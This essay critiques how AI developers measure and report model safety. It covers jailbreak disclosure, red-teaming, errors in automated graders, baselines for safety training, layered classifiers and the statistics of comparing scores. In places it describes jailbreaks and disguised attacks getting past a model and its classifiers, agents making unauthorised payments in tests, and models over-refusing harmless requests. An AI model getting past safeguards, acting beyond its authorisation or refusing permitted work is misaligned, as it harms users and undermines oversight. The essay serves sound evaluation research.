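Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. If so, a company could truthfully say it had fixed every reported jailbreak while outsiders knew of others.

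Red-teamers have good reason to keep some details private, because attackers can use a working jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report for this reason. They gave the companies an unredacted version before publication and offer it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. OpenAI goes further in its GPT-5.5 bounty, where a non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

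The risk of misuse is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of testers, their hours or the severity of what they found, because these figures reveal little about how to repeat an attack. Reporting a very short time to the first jailbreak could draw attackers to a weak model, but a developer could fix the model first, then publish that time along with the time testers needed to break the fixed version.

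### From "security theater" to shared tests

Researchers criticized loose reporting well before these exercises. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry exercises and the research literature and found significant questions about what red-teaming meant and what role it should play in regulation. They thought it could be valuable but argued that presenting it as a solution to every risk came close to "security theater". They also wrote a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

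The disagreement continued into 2025. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, acknowledged many open questions about how to run an exercise. It recommended testing whole products against realistic attacks instead of testing the model alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objected that most exercises focused too narrowly on technical flaws in models. In its broader sense, red-teaming means questioning whether a proposed solution suits the problem. A team might conclude, for example, that a company shouldn't give an agent access to its payment system, a finding that a count of jailbreaks would not include.

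Since then, several groups have worked to make results more comparable. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that measures a system's safety with and without jailbreaks, using the same criteria both times. FAR.AI published its test as part of a "Minimal Standard", a list of common attacks that it thinks every leading model should withstand. The Norwegian research centre Simula reports in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it has compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability.

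Automated tests are easier to compare when they use the same attacks and criteria, but human effort is harder to standardise. Developers could start with a table listing each group's size, experience, total hours, the longest time any one member spent, the access the group had and its result on an older model.

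## Who decides whether an answer was harmful?

An automated grader is usually a language model that receives a written policy, the conversation and the tested model's reply, and returns a verdict. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, a results page from May 2025, describes an "autograder" that checks whether a reply broke OpenAI's policy and whether the model complied with a harmless request.

Some graders return a score, which the developer then converts into a verdict. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, uses models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to score each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (illegal content or explicit grooming instructions). The graders must ignore any claim that a request is for fiction or research, so a grooming script in a short story should score as badly as one requested directly. Replies that score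 above a cut-off count as failures.

### Whose definition of harm?

The cut-off matters most for replies that help a little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses a five-level scale, where level 3 is partial compliance, meaning some relevant information with heavy caveats or missing steps. It counts everything from level 3 up as harmful, even if the information wouldn't work in practice, whereas StrongREJECT's grader would give a useless answer a low score. As in the earlier example of the man looking for his former girlfriend, a stricter rule lowers the score without any change in the model. A model trained to give as much help as is safe probably produces more partial replies than one that simply refuses, so its score depends more on the cut-off.

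The score also depends on the developer's policy. Companies' rules differ, so OpenAI and another company could mark the same reply differently without either grader making a mistake. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a general description of how its models should behave, but its cards contain much less about the rules and cases behind each score. Willison (2025), a software developer, complained that the GPT-5.1 card gave "vanishingly little detail" about the Production Benchmarks beyond category names such as "extremism". A reader who doesn't know how the policy treats, say, a novelist's question about poisons can't tell whether a score of 95% reflects a strict or a lenient standard.

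Graders don't always apply the policy they receive. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 graders altered policies. One policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of prompts in four languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the new policies, but they changed only about 5%. Measured against the ordinary policy, they were about as accurate without the policy text as with it.

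The graders were capable of following the new rules. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the graders followed the changes more than twice as well. They had apparently learned a definition of "unsafe" in training and kept applying it. This matters more for a developer with unusual rules, such as a news organisation that needs frank descriptions of violence, than for one whose policy resembles that definition.

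Developers can train graders to follow a policy more closely. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models trained to label content using any policy the user supplies. OpenAI gave them several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, and an internal OpenAI model scored 52.2%. This method gives lower figures than scoring each label separately would. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, 52.2% would mean about 94% accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or say whether any of these models grade the tests in its model cards.

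### How a good grader can distort a high score

A grader can make two kinds of mistake, so its accuracy takes two numbers to describe. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of unsafe replies that it catches. Specificity (Sp) is the share of safe replies that it passes. The unsafe rate that a developer observes combines the failures the grader catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = Se × true rate + (1 − Sp) × (1 − true rate)

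Solving for the true rate gives

true unsafe rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 0.5% of the time, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 10,000 replies, the expected results are roughly:

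| | Grader flags | Grader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe replies | 100 | 9,850 | 9,950 |
| Total | 140 | 9,860 | 10,000 |

If there are 199 safe replies for every unsafe one, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the safe replies, a model card would report an unsafe rate of about 1.4%. That is nearly three times the true rate, and about seven in ten flags would be false.

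If the developer then halved the true unsafe rate to 0.25%, the reported rate would fall only from 1.4% to 1.2%. Raising the grader's specificity from 99% to 99.5%, with the same model, would lower the reported rate from 1.4% to 0.9%. When almost all replies are already safe, a small improvement in the grader can therefore look like a larger safety gain than actually halving the harmful replies.

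On a harder test, the same grader would make the model look safer than it is. If the true unsafe rate were 20%, the measured rate would be 16.8%, because missed failures would outnumber false alarms. This grader's two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is about 4.8%.

The same reported rate can result from very different true rates, depending on the grader's errors. In Anthropic's single-turn test of Claude Opus 4.1, the grader marked 1.24% of replies to harmful requests as unacceptable. The true rate could be zero if the grader wrongly marked 1.24% of safe replies, or about 2.5% if it marked no safe replies but missed half of the unacceptable ones.

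A very high safety score limits how many false alarms the grader can have raised, but not how many failures it can have missed. If a developer reports that 99.95% of replies were safe, the grader can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.05% of the safe ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case of misses from a test of agents that handle transactions, in which the grader reported no failures but human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction can't recover these failures, because the formula gives zero or a negative number when the observed failure rate is zero. A score of 100% therefore needs a human check of the replies that passed.

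False alarms also add up when an attacker can retry a request. If one flagged reply is enough to count a request as broken, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, with independent errors, then a model that never gives unsafe help would still be marked as failing on about 63% of requests after 100 attempts at each.

### What developers disclose about their graders

OpenAI found grader errors in its GPT-5.2 jailbreak test. It also checked the models' failures by hand in a test of images and text about self-harm, and found that some were false alarms. It concluded that the model met its safety requirements for launch and said it would fix the grader later.

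Checking flagged replies by hand catches false alarms but not missed failures. If OpenAI reviewed the 140 flags in the example above, it would discard 100 and report an unsafe rate of 0.4%, slightly below the true 0.5%. To find the ten missed failures, it would have to review replies that had passed, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would contain only about one. Developers also have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a good one, so review tends to raise published safety scores.

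In October 2025, OpenAI published automated and human assessments of a GPT-5 update meant to improve the model's replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains scores from automated graders. The human assessments are in a separate post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for which psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. That post also gives automated scores. The percentages below are the shares of replies that were undesired and the amounts by which those shares fell.

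| Subject | Automated grader, August to October GPT-5 | Fall according to the grader | Fall according to clinicians, GPT-4o to October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | 42% |

Both methods showed an improvement in all three subjects, which is some evidence that the update worked. But the two columns of reductions have different baselines, since the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. The improvement on self-harm was the largest of the three in the clinicians' ratings and the smallest in the automated grader's. GPT-4o may have been especially weak on self-harm, or the clinicians and the grader may have applied different criteria. Readers would need both verdicts on the same replies to distinguish these explanations,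 and OpenAI doesn't publish them in either document.

### When people disagree

The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two people who each approve half of all replies at random will agree on about half of them by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In CAREBench, pairs of parents agreed on 78% of verdicts, for a kappa of 0.525, which Krishna-Kumar and colleagues describe as moderate.

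Disagreement between people limits how accurate a grader can appear. If two clinicians disagree on a quarter of replies, a grader that disagrees with one of them equally often may be no worse than the other. The correction formula assumes that human labels are correct, so it does not account for this disagreement. A developer can have several people label each reply and use the majority label, but when clinicians are divided, the "true unsafe rate" still depends partly on which ones the developer hired.

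Automated graders do well by this standard in some tests. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that two language models agreed with three human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another, although on only 80 examples. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority verdict of five models on whether a reply was harmful differed from that of three people in 39 of 500 cases. The researchers classed only five of the 39 as plain grader errors, and most of the rest as borderline or dependent on culture. That may understate the graders' errors, because the three people agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.84).

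### Error rates in outside research

Other studies found much larger errors. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four openly available safety graders on 100 replies, half of them harmful. The graders missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the safe ones. Rewriting the replies in the style of a story, without changing what they conveyed, raised one grader's miss rate from 12% to 36%.

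If a grader marks 10% of harmless replies as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful reply would score only 90%. Developers that report scores of 99% must have graders that make this mistake much less often on their own tests, perhaps because many of the replies are plain refusals, which are easy to grade. A grader's error rate on one set of replies doesn't carry over to another, so a developer needs to check its grader on replies from the test it is reporting.

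Graders can also err mostly in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that a human check of 500 verdicts found 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless related material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. A grader with this weakness would penalise a model for explaining its refusals. Several graders in *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights test, missed more violations than they falsely reported. Another grader's own safety filter often stopped it from marking bad replies. If a developer dropped these unmarked replies from the total, the tested model would look safer.

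Published error rates can mislead. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7% for its grader. But it divides both the 26 misses and the 10 false alarms by all 270 replies checked, when the misses should be divided by the number of unsafe replies and the false alarms by the number of safe ones. The other figures in the same table imply about 195 unsafe and 75 safe replies, which makes both error rates about 13%. Someone who put 3.7% into the correction formula would greatly underestimate how often the grader marks safe replies as unsafe.

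*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results. One automated grader flagged replies to attacks as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged replies and judged about 78% of them harmless. On a balanced sample of these replies, four other graders were right only slightly more often than chance. The sample is deliberately hard, since it leaves out every reply the first grader didn't flag, and the four graders are older open models. The result therefore doesn't show that graders perform this badly across a whole test.

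The study shows that false alarms can change the result of a comparison. One attack sends up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the grader many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack appeared to be the most successful, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Using several graders didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they all agreed on the wrong answer. Requiring more than one flagged reply before counting a request as broken made the results more reliable.

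Graders' accuracy also varies by subject. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that graders' verdicts matched people's 62% to 71% of the time overall, but less than 60% of the time on self-harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders were better at identifying explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A difference between two category scores on a model card may therefore come partly from the grader's uneven accuracy.

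### Do graders favour their own family?

The evidence suggests that a grader's general strictness affects its verdicts more than any conflict of interest from grading its own developer's models. *aipsy-judge* (2026) compares verdicts from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini graders on 3,000 items about psychological safety. On the safety of advice, Claude flagged 15.3% of replies as failures, GPT-5 flagged 4.1% and Gemini flagged 1.5%, so a developer could change the failure rate tenfold by choosing a different grader.

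The Gemini grader also scored Gemini's replies almost a full point higher than the other two graders did. Most of that gap may come from general leniency rather than favouritism, because the Gemini grader's scores across all replies were about 0.7 points higher on average than the others'.

*DistressBench* (2026) separates the two effects for three graders and 25 models and finds no meaningful preference for a grader's own family. Its most lenient grader, Llama 4 Maverick, ranked its own replies last of the 25. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the effect in the wider research as small and inconsistent. In one study it cites, eight of 20 graders favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

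A grader that favours neither model can still distort a comparison if it is more accurate on one than the other. If two models both have a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, but one explains its refusals in a way that raises the grader's false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1%, their printed rates would be 0.9% and 1.4%. Using one correction for both models wouldn't remove the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case, from a test of academic questions, in which a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Developers can avoid this by having people label replies from each model separately.

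### Why developers still use automated graders

People can't mark every reply in large tests. Seven models answering CAREBench's 500 prompts produce 3,500 replies, and a test with repeated attacks may produce millions. An automated grader can mark an old model and a new one by the same rules on the same day, while human reviewers get tired and change their standards. Automation also spares people from reading disturbing material. The annotators who labelled data for Alloula and colleagues received extra pay for safety work and access to mental health support, and could skip anything they found distressing.

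Developers can keep most of these benefits and still measure the grader's errors. Lee and colleagues propose having people label a sample of replies to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, then using those estimates to correct the results of the full test. They also give a way to calculate a margin of error that accounts for the size of the human-labeled sample.

When failures are rare, measuring a grader's accuracy takes a large sample. People would need to label about 1,500 safe replies to establish that its specificity is 99%, give or take half a percentage point. In the example with an observed rate of 1.4%, that uncertainty alone would put the corrected unsafe rate anywhere between zero and 1.1%. On the harder test, where the observed rate was 16.8%, the corrected rate would be between 19.5% and 20.5%.

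## How much of the result is due to safety training?

An accurate grader can establish how often a model handles harmful requests acceptably, but not why. To find out how much of the score comes from safety training, a developer would test the same model before and after that training, with the same prompts, settings and grader:

effect of safety training = safe response rate after − safe response rate before

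Model cards mostly compare a new model with its predecessor instead. The two models usually differ in their training data, their size and how they reason, as well as in their safety training. Suppose that a developer had all four of these safe response rates:

| | Before safety training | After safety training | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| New model | 80% | 95% | 15 points |

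Safety training did much less for the new model, which was already safer before the training, perhaps because the developer had removed more dangerous material from its training data. A reader might conclude that the safety training had improved if the card showed only the figures after training, 90% and 95%.

Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) claims major improvements over previous Gemma models in every category of content safety. Google both filtered sensitive data out of the training data and trained the models to follow its safety policies, and a comparison with older models can't separate the effects of the two. OpenAI credits new training techniques for GPT-6 Astra's better resistance to cyber jailbreaks, but its evidence is a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also describes alignment work on Astra that ran from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of replies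 in reinforcement learning. A baseline model that skipped only the last stage would still include the effects of the earlier ones.

A score can also change because the developer made the model more or less cautious, even if the model is no better or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused too many harmless requests. Google trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse less, and warned that this could affect its automated safety scores. Staff who reviewed the apparent failures found that most were grading errors or not egregious. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI instead tightened the default restrictions on cybersecurity help, and acknowledged that the models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*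 (2026).

### What GPT-4's 82% compared

Developers have measured new models against their predecessors since at least 2023, when OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* stated that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm.

OpenAI gives these figures right after saying that its safety measures made GPT-4 safer than versions of the model without them. But the figures compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older and less capable model that had its own RLHF training, not with a version of GPT-4 that lacked the safety measures. The 82% therefore understates the effect of safety training if GPT-4 without it would have answered more disallowed requests than GPT-3.5 did, and overstates the effect if it would have answered fewer.

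The 82% is also a relative reduction, which hides the rate that it started from. Here are two invented starting rates that fit it equally well:

| GPT-3.5 answers | GPT-4 answers | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of disallowed requests | 9% | 82% | 41 points |
| 1% of disallowed requests | 0.18% | 82% | 0.82 points |

In the first case, GPT-4 would still answer about one disallowed request in 11, and in the second about one in 560. The report shows the real rates only as bars in a chart, without printing the numbers.

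The GPT-4 Technical Report gives the rates for both models on a test in which they continue snippets of text from the web. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, and GPT-3.5 6.48%. That is a relative reduction of 89% and an absolute reduction of 5.75 percentage points. Because the report gives both rates, readers can see that even the older model's text was usually not toxic on this test.

The 29% figure is also ambiguous. If GPT-3.5 had followed the policies on 60% of sensitive requests, "29% more often" could mean a rate of 77% (60% × 1.29) or 89% (60% + 29 points).

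Even the name of the baseline can be too vague, because "GPT-3.5" can refer to more than one model. In blind comparisons of replies to the same prompts, people preferred GPT-4's reply to that of one GPT-3.5 model on 70.2% of prompts, but to GPT-3.5 Turbo's on only 61.1%.

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), an outside study, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions that neither model was supposed to answer directly, with the replies labelled by hand. In March 2023 GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the questions and GPT-3.5 answered 2%. By June the figures were 5% and 8%. These results show that "safer than GPT-3.5" means little without a date and a set of prompts. They don't refute OpenAI's claim, because the questions were different and the GPT-3.5 tested may have had more safety training than OpenAI's baseline.

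### Before what, exactly?

The GPT-4 report also contains a comparison much closer to the ideal. TruthfulQA is a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Before RLHF, GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's later training raised accuracy to around 60%, from 30% for an earlier version. Because OpenAI also tested the untrained version, readers can tell that most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 came from the later training and not from the bigger model underneath. (OpenAI notes that it didn't check whether the RLHF data overlapped with the test.)

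The same kind of comparison showed that the later training made GPT-4's confidence less accurate on a multiple-choice test. Before the training, the probability it assigned to an answer generally matched the chance that the answer was right, but the match was much worse afterwards. Comparing GPT-4 only with GPT-3.5 couldn't have shown that the training was responsible.

Neither result concerns harmful requests, for which the report gives only single examples from early and late versions. In one example, an early GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version suggested tobacco shops and duty-free. The early version had already had some RLHF and had become too cautious, so a comparison that starts there shows further training making the model more willing to help.

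Developers could use at least two other baselines, the raw pre-trained model and the helpful-only version. The raw model may respond to a harmful request with a list of similar requests. Suppose it gives usable harmful help on 20% of requests, the helpful-only model on 95% and the finished model on 2%. Safety training then lowers the rate by 93 points from the helpful-only model, but the finished model is only 18 points below the raw one. The helpful-only version is the better baseline for measuring what refusal training adds to a working assistant.

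### The refusals that came from somewhere else

A product's safety score can also be high when the model's own safety training has had almost no effect. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), by the independent evaluator SecureBio, contains an example. OpenAI gave SecureBio several variants of the model with different safeguards, and SecureBio measured how often each variant refused the requests in a screening-evasion test, all of which a safe model should refuse.

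| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree: no biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Biological classifiers off, early variant | 2.1% |
| Biological classifiers off, revised variant | 100% |
| Full production safeguards, all three configurations | 100% |

The railfree variant is the missing baseline. Compared with it, the early variant's own training added 2.1 percentage points on this test, and the revised variant's training added 100 points. Earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request with their classifiers off, so the new model had lost almost all of this protection.

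Testing the production configurations could not have shown this, because system-level safeguards blocked every request throughout the assessment. A tester with access only to the finished product would have reported a 100% refusal rate whether or not the model would have refused on its own.

SecureBio received access on October 26th and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6th and released the model on November 17th. The repair mattered because an attacker might get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and OpenAI may turn them off for users it trusts. In either case, the early variant would have refused about one such request in 50.

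The early variant's help outside the 2.1% was not always fully harmful, because in some cases it replaced the dangerous material with something harmless before continuing. SecureBio warns, though, that this kind of help could still transfer to harmful uses. The revised variant's 100% also needs some caution, because OpenAI made the revision after learning about failures on the same test.

System-level safeguards can make the model's own behaviour hard to study. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, calls some of its estimates preliminary because providers' systems refused so many requests that few of the agents' own decisions were left to evaluate. However, LatchBio attributes Grok 4.6's refusals mainly to the model itself, unlike those of other models it had assessed.

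Companies can also change the safeguards outside a model without changing the model's name. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions and answer permitted ones. During the three months SecureBio spent finishing the test and its paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of hazardous questions rose by almost 30% because Google had added refusals at the API level. The change had no effect on the permitted questions. Someone who compared results from the start and end of that period without knowing about the change could easily have attributed the increase to better safety training.

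The opposite problem arises when a test leaves out a safeguard that the product has. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August updates, reports a safe completion rate on sexual content of 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 97.0% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI ran the test without the extra system-level safeguard it uses to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. The product may therefore be no worse, even though the model itself declined on this measure.

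Outside testers can help by reporting the configuration with every result. SecureBio's policy is to disclose which configurations it had access to and to say publicly when it considers that access insufficient.

### What a system prompt can add

Some of a product's safety comes from the written instructions in its system prompt. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives results for the model on the API without a system prompt, and on claude.ai, its consumer product, with a nearly final version of that product's system prompt.

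| Claude Opus 5 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, single requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Over-refusal rate | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Appropriate conduct in longer child-safety conversations | 86% | 99% |

On single requests, Claude Opus 5's share of harmful replies was 60% lower on claude.ai than on the API (1.46% against 3.66%), but its over-refusal rate was five times as high. The 2.2-point gap in harmful replies is about twice the gap between Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the API. Which model looks safer can also depend on the setting. Claude Sonnet 5 had a lower harmless response rate than Opus 4.8 on the API (96.65% against 97.46%) but a higher one on claude.ai (99.20% against 98.79%).

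The system prompt may not account for all of the 2.2-point gap between Anthropic's API and claude.ai results for Opus 5, because the API results combine runs with and without thinking, whereas the claude.ai results all use thinking. If the API figure is a simple average of the two modes, thinking could explain the whole gap only if it raised the harmless response rate by 4.4 points, from 94.14% to 98.54%. For Claude Opus 4, extended thinking made a difference of 0.79 points. An effect of that size would account for about 0.4 of the 2.2 points, leaving most of the gap to the system prompt. But Opus 5 is a different model, and a direct test would need to compare the two settings with thinking on in both.

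A company that builds a children's tutor on the API doesn't get claude.ai's system prompt automatically. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards. If the company writes no safety instructions of its own, the 86% is the more relevant figure, and the 99% could mislead someone choosing a model for the tutor.

The amount of reasoning matters in OpenAI's cards too. For the August updates to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, because most use happens at those settings. It ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

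Both choices are sensible, but the results describe the same model under different conditions. A reader can't combine the card's hacking score with its safe completion rate and conclude that a model with that much skill refuses that often. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models follow safety policies, so the low setting may make them look less safe than they are at higher settings. But a jailbreak that works at maximum effort may get a more capable answer. Running the safety tests at both settings would show how much the safety score depends on reasoning.

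### When two safeguards prevent the same failures

OpenAI's card for Astra contains a useful comparison of results with a single safeguard off and on. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplace software and counted "misaligned outcomes", such as unauthorised payments. It then repeated the tests with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. OpenAI gives the policy to agents by default.

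| Runs with a misaligned outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Going from Sol without the policy to Astra with it lowers the rate by 15.8 points. How much of that comes from the new model depends on which change is made first. If the developer changes the model first, the model accounts for 15.4 points and the policy for 0.4. If it adds the policy first, the policy accounts for 10.8 points and the model for 5.0.

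Both calculations are correct. They differ because Astra and the policy prevent many of the same failures, and whichever is added first is credited with preventing them. Averaging the two orders gives 10.2 points to the model and 5.6 to the policy, but this split is only a convention. It is more useful to report that the new model added 5.0 points for users who already had the policy and 15.4 for a developer who runs the model without it.

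The overlap is also a reason not to judge a safeguard by its effect on one model. The confirmation policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. A model card for Astra alone would make the policy look nearly useless, although it would matter much more if a later model were more prone to unauthorised transactions.

### Multiplying failure rates

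Companies often describe their safeguards as layers, so that an attack has to get through all of them. If a model fails on 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 5%, multiplying gives a combined rate of 0.5%, which again holds only if the failures are independent. In general,

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(classifier misses, given that the model fails)

An attack disguised well enough to get past the model may well get past the classifier too. Suppose that a developer tries 1,000 attacks, 900 plain and 100 carefully disguised, and that within each group the model and the classifier fail independently.

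| | Attacks | Model fails | Classifier misses | Both fail (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 900 | 45 (5%) | 18 (2%) | 0.9 |
| Disguised | 100 | 55 (55%) | 32 (32%) | 17.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) | 18.5 (1.85%) |

Overall, the model still fails on 10% of attacks and the classifier still misses 5%, but 1.85% of attacks get past both, nearly four times the 0.5% expected from multiplying the two rates. This is because the classifier misses 18.5% of the attacks that beat the model. An attacker who knows to use only disguised attacks succeeds 17.6% of the time.

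The combined rate could be anywhere from zero to 5% with the same two totals. A developer can lower it by training the classifier on attacks that have succeeded against the model, so that each layer stops attacks that the other misses.

In Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, extra safeguards cut the attacker's success rate per attempt by almost half. Roughly, more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded without the safeguards still got through. The attacker could also adapt to the safeguards, so the attacks in the two runs weren't identical.

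The same formula shows the risk of the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. When combined with the classifiers, both the early and revised variants score 100% on the test until someone finds a way to disguise requests. Suppose a disguise got 5% of the test's requests past the classifiers without affecting the model's own behaviour. The early variant would refuse 2.1% of those, so about 4.9% of all the requests would get through both layers. None would get through with the revised variant.

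The reliable way to get a combined rate for the model and classifier is to measure it. A developer can run the complete system on the attacks, or save time by running the classifier only on the attacks that succeed against the model. To show what each layer contributes, the developer also has to publish the result for the model alone.

### What helpful-only versions are for

Developers already have the version of the model needed for a before-and-after comparison. In a test of influence campaigns, Anthropic had the helpful-only version of Opus 5 try to run a political manipulation operation by itself. That version remained well below the capability needed for an autonomous operation. Anthropic adds that the fully trained model continued to refuse these tasks.

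A helpful-only model's results measure what the model could do for a malicious user, and the finished model's refusal rate measures whether it agrees to try. The two together are more informative than either alone. If a helpful-only model could complete only 10 of 100 harmful tasks, safety training would prevent at most 10 completed tasks, even if the finished model refused all 100. If the helpful-only model could complete 90, the same refusal rate would mean that training prevented far more harm.

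Refusal training also leaves most of the knowledge in place, so someone who gets past the refusals reaches a model with nearly the same expertise. SecureBio gave four pre-release variants of GPT-6.2 Astra a difficult virology test, and each scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions it agreed to answer.

To measure the effect of safety training on refusals, a developer would run the helpful-only version and the finished model on the same harmful requests and report both safe response rates. The helpful-only score might be close to zero, as the railfree variant's was in SecureBio's test, but it could be higher. If a model without refusal training already gave harmless replies to 30% of the prompts, perhaps because it misunderstood them or lacked the knowledge to help, then 30 points of the finished model's 97% would not be due to safety training. The developer should also run both versions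 on the harmless requests, since the difference in over-refusal rates would show how much the training increased refusals of legitimate requests.

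## When is a difference between two scores real?

If a developer tests the same model twice, with fresh prompts of the same kind each time, the two scores will usually differ a little, because chance affects which prompts are in each test and how the model words its replies. A gap between two models is therefore evidence of a real difference only if it is larger than chance would usually produce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses statistical theory and research on experimental design to explain how to judge this for language models. Its worked example compares two models on tests of mathematics, coding and multilingual school arithmetic.

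### The margin of error

For a rate p measured on n independent replies, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the developer repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many replies. To compare two models tested independently, with margins m₁ and m₂, a reader needs the margin for the difference:

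margin for the difference = √(m₁² + m₂²)

Anthropic reported over-refusal rates of 0.08% (± 0.09) for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% (± 0.07) for Claude Opus 4. It doesn't define the ±, but if these are 95% margins, the difference is 0.03 points ± 0.11, so Opus 4.1 could refuse slightly more or slightly fewer harmless requests than Opus 4. The two models' harmless response rates differ by 1.49 points ± 0.52, so that improvement is very unlikely to be chance.

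A gap as small as 0.03 percentage points would stand out only with about 55,000 harmless requests per model. Anthropic's newer tests seem to be roughly that large. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.1 is about 4.5 times as wide as the one for Claude Opus 5 at nearly the same over-refusal rate, which implies that the Opus 5 test used roughly 20 times as many replies. The Opus 5 card gives over-refusal rates of 0.09% (± 0.02) for that model and 0.35% (± 0.04) for Claude Opus 4.8, a gap several times the margin of error.

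A large difference between two scores can be less certain than a small one. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt, Opus 5 behaved appropriately 69% of the time (± 9) and Opus 4.8 61% (± 10). These margins suggest that each model was tested on only about 100 conversations. The eight-point difference has a margin of 13 points, so chance could easily explain it. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 0.26-point difference in over-refusals.

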